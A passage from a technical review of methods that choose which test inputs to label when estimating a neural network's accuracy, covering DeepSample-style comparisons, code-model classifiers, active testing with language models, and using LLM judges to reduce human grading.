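where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and det is the determinant. G(S) is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images described by (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second is (0.9, 0.1) instead, the diversity is only 0.01, and it is zero for two identical images. The set can't contain more images than there are values in each description, or the determinant is always zero.

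The measure needs neither the tested network nor its training data. However, it was designed to find faults, and *DeepGD* (2023) also uses it for that. The other diversity method measures the spread of the same image descriptions by their standard deviation.

### The errors

The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, across the four budgets for seven of the settings and for each type of task. The averages for CES on classifiers, and for PACE, DeepReduce and geometric diversity on steering, are derived from the published results.

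| Test data | Random sampling | Geometric diversity | CES | PACE | DeepReduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 4.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 15.3 |
| Film reviews, corrupted | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Digits, adversarial | 4.0 | 3.9 | 22.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Driving images, adversarial | 4.0 | 5.1 | 40.4 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Apps from 2019 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Apps, 80% malware | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
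| Apps from another collection | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| Average, 22 classifier settings | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Average, 8 steering settings | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Random sampling had the lowest average error of all the methods Zhang and colleagues compared. They count it among the methods that encourage diversity, conclude that this group beats the methods designed for estimating accuracy, and recommend diverse inputs for this purpose. Their results support random sampling more than they support choosing diverse inputs.

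The two dedicated diversity methods did no better than would be expected of random sampling. For the accuracies and budgets in the 22 classifier settings, the standard formula predicts that random sampling will have an average error of 2.2 points. Geometric diversity had an error of 2.19 and the standard deviation method 2.16, while random sampling was slightly lucky at 1.97. Over all settings, the samples with high geometric diversity contained almost the same number of failures as the random ones (21.8 compared with 21.6), which is odd for a method that should favour unusual inputs. This may be because no program can search all subsets of 200 inputs out of 10,000. If it compares only a limited number of random subsets, the one it selects will still be close to a random sample.

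They also used a statistical test that sorts the methods in each setting into groups with clearly different errors. For classifiers, random sampling was in the best group in 6 of 22 settings. DAT, which chooses data for retraining by picking shifted inputs at random and ordinary ones by uncertainty, came second with 4. For steering, LSA was in the best group in 3 of 8 settings, and random sampling and DeepEST in 2 each. LSA's average error was still 6.9 points, because its estimate for one network was off by 25 points. These rankings are weak evidence, since the test used only four results per method in each setting, one for each budget.

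### DeepEST without its weights

DeepEST appears to be one of the worst methods for classifiers, with an average error of 22.7 points. But Zhang and colleagues define every method's estimate as the network's accuracy on the selected inputs, which for DeepEST leaves out the reweighting that makes its estimate unbiased.

The failure counts confirm this. On ordinary digits with LeNet-5, DeepEST's samples contained 34.75 failures on average, out of an average budget of 125 labels. A plain average therefore gives an accuracy of about 72%, which is 26.5 points below the true 98.7% and close to the published error of 26.35.

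Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST selects too many failures to represent the dataset. But the 22.7-point error was calculated without DeepEST's weights, so it measures how much the weights had to correct, not how well DeepEST estimates accuracy. The study therefore can't rank DeepEST against the other methods. This objection doesn't apply to CES, PACE and DeepReduce, which use a plain average by design. In steering, where LSA guided the selection, DeepEST's plain average was off by only 2.0 points, probably because LSA didn't lead it to many extra failures.

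DeepReduce normally sets its own sample size, which was at least 250 inputs in its inventors' experiments, so a budget of 50 to 200 may stop it before it has finished covering neurons. That could explain its errors of 9 to 26 points on ordinary film reviews.

### CES on adversarial data

CES had by far its largest errors on two of the adversarial sets. LeNet-5 was right on 98.7% of ordinary digits but only 50.1% of a mixture that was half ordinary and half altered, so it must have failed on nearly all of the altered digits. A sample split evenly between the two kinds would have given almost exactly the right accuracy. CES missed by 22 points, so its samples must typically have contained about 73% of one kind and 27% of the other.

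CES picked too many altered driving images. Its samples contained an average of 91 steering errors, compared with 56 in random samples, both averaged over several definitions of an error. This fits the suspicion that CES picks too many inputs from nearly empty sections, since an altered image may push some neurons to unusual values. Even without these two sets, CES had an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.7 for random sampling.

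Zhang and colleagues find that the ranking of the methods hardly depends on the type of shift, but CES also ranked higher than usual under label shift. On the three classifier settings with this shift, it had the lowest average error of any method, 1.1 points compared with 1.6 for random sampling. A sample that matches the neurons of the last hidden layer should also contain roughly the right share of each predicted class, which helps when the network is better at some classes than at others. Three settings with three runs each are too few to be sure that the advantage is real.

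## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that classify images. A language model is a network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers can fine-tune one (train it further on labelled examples) to sort texts into classes. It then has confidence values and a last hidden layer like any other classifier, so testers can apply the same selection methods. When a language model writes free text, its output doesn't come from a fixed list of classes, so most of the methods need changes.

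### Thirteen methods on models for code

Asgari and colleagues (2026) checked whether the DeepSample findings hold for classifiers of program code. They used 17 published models with accuracies from 42% to 99%. Three of the models judge whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing (clone detection), five look for security flaws in C code, and nine look for technical debt, here meaning weaknesses that developers admit to leaving in their code. The test sets contain 415,416 inputs for clone detection, 2,732 for security flaws and 1,255 for technical debt. Labels are expensive here too, since confirming a flaw may take a security analyst.

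The study compared random sampling with 12 other methods, six from earlier work on neural networks and six from survey statistics. Each of the 12 needs an auxiliary variable and was tested with seven. Four of these variables measure the model's uncertainty: confidence, entropy, DeepGini and margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities). The other three measure surprise in the model's internal values: LSA, DSA and MDSA, a version based on the Mahalanobis distance. Every combination ran 30 times at each budget from 50 to 800 labels.

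The table shows the RMSE in percentage points with 200 labels, as a range over the seven auxiliary variables. Random sampling uses none of them, so it has one value per task.

| Method | Clone detection | Technical debt | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| k-center strata | 1.9–2.3 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.8–3.3 |
| D-squared strata | 2.0–2.4 | 2.2–3.2 | 3.1–3.4 |
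| SUPS | 2.2–2.7 | 3.0–3.5 | 3.1–3.9 |
| GBS | 1.9–3.0 | 2.4–3.5 | 3.2–3.7 |
| SSRS | 1.9–5.7 | 2.2–7.4 | 2.9–5.9 |
| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 4.9–8.8 | 8.4–9.6 |
| RHC-S | 8.5–11.3 | 6.1–13.2 | 12.5–16.7 |
| Pivotal sampling | 11.6–18.9 | 22.2–26.0 | 15.9–32.7 |

None of the older methods reliably beat random sampling. The k-center method beat it in every column with every auxiliary variable, and the D-squared method did the same except for two ties.

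The margin is small, though. Averaged over the auxiliary variables, the k-center method had a relative efficiency of roughly 0.7 on clone detection, 0.6 on technical debt and 0.8 on security flaws. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because the study describes its random sampling as allowing repeats. Drawing 200 of the 1,255 technical debt inputs without repeats would give an RMSE of about 3.1 points instead of 3.4. Compared with random sampling without repeats, the k-center method's relative efficiency would be about 0.75 on technical debt and 0.9 on security flaws.

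### How the two best methods form strata

Both methods turn one auxiliary variable into a risk score for every input, then proceed as follows:

1. Choose one input's score as the first centre.
2. Add centres until there is one for each stratum. The k-center method always adds the score farthest from its nearest existing centre. The D-squared method picks the next centre at random, with a probability proportional to the square of that distance.
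3. Put every input in the stratum of its nearest centre.
4. Sample and calculate the estimate as in ordinary stratified sampling.

Suppose five pieces of code have risk scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.90, and the first centre is 0.02. The k-center method adds 0.90 and then 0.45, so the three low scores form one stratum and the other two get a stratum each. The D-squared method would have an 80% chance of picking 0.90 as its second centre and a 19% chance of picking 0.45.

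PACE uses the same farthest-first rule to choose which unclustered inputs to label, so it tends to select extreme ones. Here the rule only sets the boundaries between strata. Inputs are still sampled at random within each stratum, so the estimate is unbiased.

The failure counts suggest that both methods divide the labels roughly in proportion to stratum size. On technical debt, the k-center samples contained 79 to 80 failures on average, and random samples contained 80. This would explain the modest but steady gains, which are typical of proportional allocation. SSRS also groups inputs by score, but it sets the number of labels for each group by how much the score varies there. It matched the k-center method when guided by DSA, but had more than twice the error on clone detection when guided by confidence. The new methods may therefore perform better more because of how they allocate labels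 than because of how they choose centres.

### Why different signals suit different goals

Across all tasks and budgets, LSA and MDSA gave the most accurate estimates, while confidence and margin exposed the most failures. In the security task, for example, DeepEST with DeepGini scores found 95 failures among 200 pieces of code, while random sampling found 77. The k-center and D-squared methods found barely more failures than random sampling on any task.

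Asgari and colleagues suggest that internal values help with code because two programs can look different but do the same thing, while a tiny change can introduce a serious error. Comparing inputs with the training data may reveal such unusual ones even when the model is confident.

The design of the selection method matters at least as much. The k-center method was about equally accurate with confidence and LSA (errors of 1.9 and 2.0 points on clone detection, 3.1 and 3.0 on security flaws). The choice of signal made a large difference to methods that use it to decide how many labels each region gets. On clone detection, 2-UPS had an RMSE of 7.7 points with confidence and 2.8 with LSA. Confidence values tend to cluster near 1, so the few doubtful inputs stand out. This is ideal for finding failures, but it leaves the confident inputs with very few labels, which makes the accuracy estimate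 unstable.

### Errors that contradict the theory

Pivotal sampling and RHC-S should not have done so badly, since both are unbiased or nearly so in theory, and RHC-S should be slightly more precise than SUPS. Some of the large errors could come from heavily weighted failures, which occasionally make an estimate jump, but the failure counts suggest a fault in the programs that ran the experiments.

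Pivotal sampling uses the same Hájek estimator as Balanced sampling, another method in the study. It is also meant to select each input with the same probability, so the two should find the same number of failures on average. With confidence as the signal, Balanced sampling found 60 failures on clone detection, 100 on technical debt and 90 on security flaws. Pivotal sampling found 42, 71 and 60, fewer than random sampling on two of the tasks. These are averages over at least 90 samples, so chance can't explain the gap.

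RHC-S and SUPS should also find similar numbers of failures, as they did in DeepSample. But on clone detection, with confidence as the auxiliary variable, RHC-S found 83 and SUPS found 44. On technical debt, RHC-S's counts are within half a failure of DeepEST's for all seven auxiliary variables, although the two methods select inputs differently. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that undetected defects may have affected their results. Their figures for Pivotal sampling and RHC-S are therefore poor evidence against the methods themselves.

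The study contains one clear case of unstable weights. On clone detection, systematic sampling with probabilities proportional to DeepGini had an RMSE of 35 points with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Balanced sampling, which selects inputs in the same way, had an RMSE of 6 points with the Hájek estimator. The published spread for systematic sampling is consistent with errors of about 2 points on two of the three models and 100 points on the third.

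### What the omission of CES leaves unknown

Asgari and colleagues left out CES because it matches the distributions of many neurons, while the methods they compared use a single score per input. They had the necessary data, since the surprise scores already require the models' internal values. Without CES, their study can't show whether it would beat random sampling on language models, or whether it would be biased as it was on CIFAR-100. To use CES on a language model, a tester would have to adapt it, because the last hidden layer produces a separate list of values for every token.

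A related method, *AcTracer* (2024), selects inputs for language models in several stages, using both hidden values and output confidence. It beat competing methods on most datasets. But *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AcTracer's estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, and that companies selling access to their models generally don't provide the hidden values.

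### An earlier test on sentiment analysis

In 2025, Asgari and colleagues, working with the DeepSample researchers, tested seven methods on DistilBERT, a small model that classified film reviews as positive or not. The three datasets contained 1,821, 3,000 and 50,000 texts, and the model's accuracy on them ranged from 89% to 92%. The researchers used confidence or entropy to guide the selection and ran each method 30 times at each of the same budgets.

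Random sampling and GBS were among the most accurate methods with both signals. The failure counts show why SSRS did so badly here. With 200 labels and confidence as the signal, it found 70 to 79 failures, where a representative sample would contain 16 to 22. It must have used most of its labels on low-confidence texts and very few on the rest.

Some of the failure counts are misleading. The smallest dataset contains only about 141 failures, but SUPS found an average of 350 with 800 labels. SUPS can draw the same text repeatedly, so its count includes repeats, which give an engineer no new information. When it used confidence, RHC-S found fewer failures than random sampling (13 compared with 17 on that dataset), but it found 50 when it used entropy. With two classes, confidence and entropy rank texts in the same order of uncertainty, so the program may have used confidence in the wrong direction.

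### Active testing with a fixed second model

Active testing originally required training a second model repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute when that model is a large language model. Berrada and colleagues avoid this by labelling a few random examples and putting them in the second model's prompt. The model can learn the task from these examples without further training. It then predicts the loss on every input once, and the tester draws inputs and applies the LURE weights as usual.

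The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and the smaller Gemma 3, all far behind today's best models. The main experiments covered four text classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels. Active testing reduced the median squared error by 32% on average, counting the labels used in the prompt, and typically by 25% to 50%. As in most of the 2021 experiments, the quantity estimated was logarithmic loss instead of accuracy, which favours active testing.

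The second model can be much smaller than the tested one. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a guide for testing the 70-billion-parameter one, and so did Gemma 3. The tester can also select inputs by the second model's entropy, and then has to run the larger model only on the n selected inputs instead of all N. ASE usually did much worse with such a small second model.

Active testing failed in one case, when the larger Llama model guided the test of a similar model on film reviews. Wrong labels caused the failure. Among the 45 reviews with the most extreme losses, 75% were mislabelled. When both models confidently predict the right answer, the predicted loss is tiny, so the review is unlikely to be selected. If the tester draws it anyway and its label is wrong, its loss is huge and gets a huge weight. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem. A tester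 collecting new labels could get a second opinion on any label that contradicts confident predictions from both models.

Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error of a single test run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses already collected and measuring how much the average varies. Their 95% intervals contained the true mean squared error 88% of the time overall and about 94% of the time in most runs once there were 100 labels.

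### When the model writes free text

A language model prompted for the capital of Australia may output "Canberra" or "It's Canberra". Its probability is split between the wordings, so each can have a low probability even when nearly all the probability goes to answers that name Canberra. Entropy computed from the token probabilities therefore mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation in phrasing.

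Testing a language model also means grading its answers instead of labelling inputs. A doctor's label for a scan can be used to test any classifier, but a grade applies to one particular answer, so a new version of the model needs new grades. For questions with a short correct answer, a program can extract the model's answer and compare it with the right one. A summary or a piece of advice needs a judgement of quality, often on a scale, and people may disagree. The sampling formulas still work if a grade between 0 and 1 replaces h.

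Liu and colleagues deal with the wording problem through semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings. A small model answers each question ten times, and a program groups answers that mean the same. If six answers are A, three are B and one is C, the entropy is 0.898 nats and the agreement is 0.6. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size. Each stratum then gets labels in proportion to

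N_j × (√(p_j(1 − p_j)) + 0.75),

where N_j is its size and p_j the average agreement in it. The square root is never above 0.5, so no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as another, apart from rounding. This caution is valuable. If all the strata turned out to be equally variable, the uneven allocation would raise the variance by at most 7%.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and GPT-5.4 models. It needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels than random sampling, for example 144 instead of 200 on a set of academic questions and 22 instead of 30 on graduate-level science. LURE did no better than random sampling, even when guided by semantic entropy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its weights, which become very large when the small model is sure of an answer that the tested model gets wrong. Small differences in their results are unreliable, because at one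 budget the method appeared to beat the theoretical optimum for its strata.

Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, got better results from LURE by changing the task. They turn the model's second choice in a multiple-choice question into a statement and have the model rate it true or false. This makes the model's uncertainty comparable across questions with different options. On two sets of medical questions and one of science questions, their best selection rule reduced the squared error by about 40%, while selection by plain entropy nearly doubled it. They compared nine rules on the same three datasets, so the best rule's gain is probably overstated. The formula for that rule favours confident answers, although they describe it as giving them less weight.

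Both studies used questions with known answers, so neither shows how well the methods work when people have to grade essays or summaries.

### Choosing which outputs people should grade

For open-ended outputs, another language model can act as a judge and score every output cheaply, while people grade only a sample. The judge's score serves as an auxiliary variable. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of using this score on three collections of human preferences between pairs of responses. They also used 19 question-answering systems, for which people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers. In the main experiments, the budget allowed for human grading of a quarter of the outputs.

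Proportional allocation over ten strata formed by the judge's score was simple and hard to beat. Compared with sampling without these strata, its relative efficiency was between 0.62 and 0.93 on the preference data and often lower on the question-answering systems, reaching 0.34 for one of them.

More elaborate methods added little or were risky. Correcting the stratified estimate with the judge's scores, as in the difference estimator, could reduce the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible coefficients. Setting the number of labels per stratum by the judge's uncertainty helped on 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 50% reduction in error to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the top stratum got five labels instead of 25 because the judge's scores there were nearly certain, although people had found only 77% of the stratum's answers supported.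 Confidence-based stratified sampling failed in the same way in 2019.

Two versions of active statistical inference, which select individual outputs, beat the simple procedure on only seven and four of the 19 systems, respectively, although one of them beat a uniform-sampling version of itself on 18. Liu and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from a pilot that used at least a fifth of the labels. This worked best when they averaged the learned allocation with the judge's, but the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

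A good judge can reduce human grading but not replace it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that decides for each output whether a human rating is worth its cost, while keeping the estimate unbiased. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), human grading could be phased out entirely only if the judge were perfect, and even an accurate judge can't reproduce every individual's preferences.

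A method that estimates each system's quality well may not be the best one for identifying the best of several systems, which is often the goal. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the judge-based allocation gave better estimates for most of the 19 systems but picked the best one in 97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, choose texts specifically for ranking systems. For machine translation, choosing the texts on which the systems' outputs differ most worked best, and their methods needed about 70% as many human grades as random selection to rank the systems equally well. The selected texts are unrepresentative by design, so their average grade would be a poor estimate of how well any one system translates.
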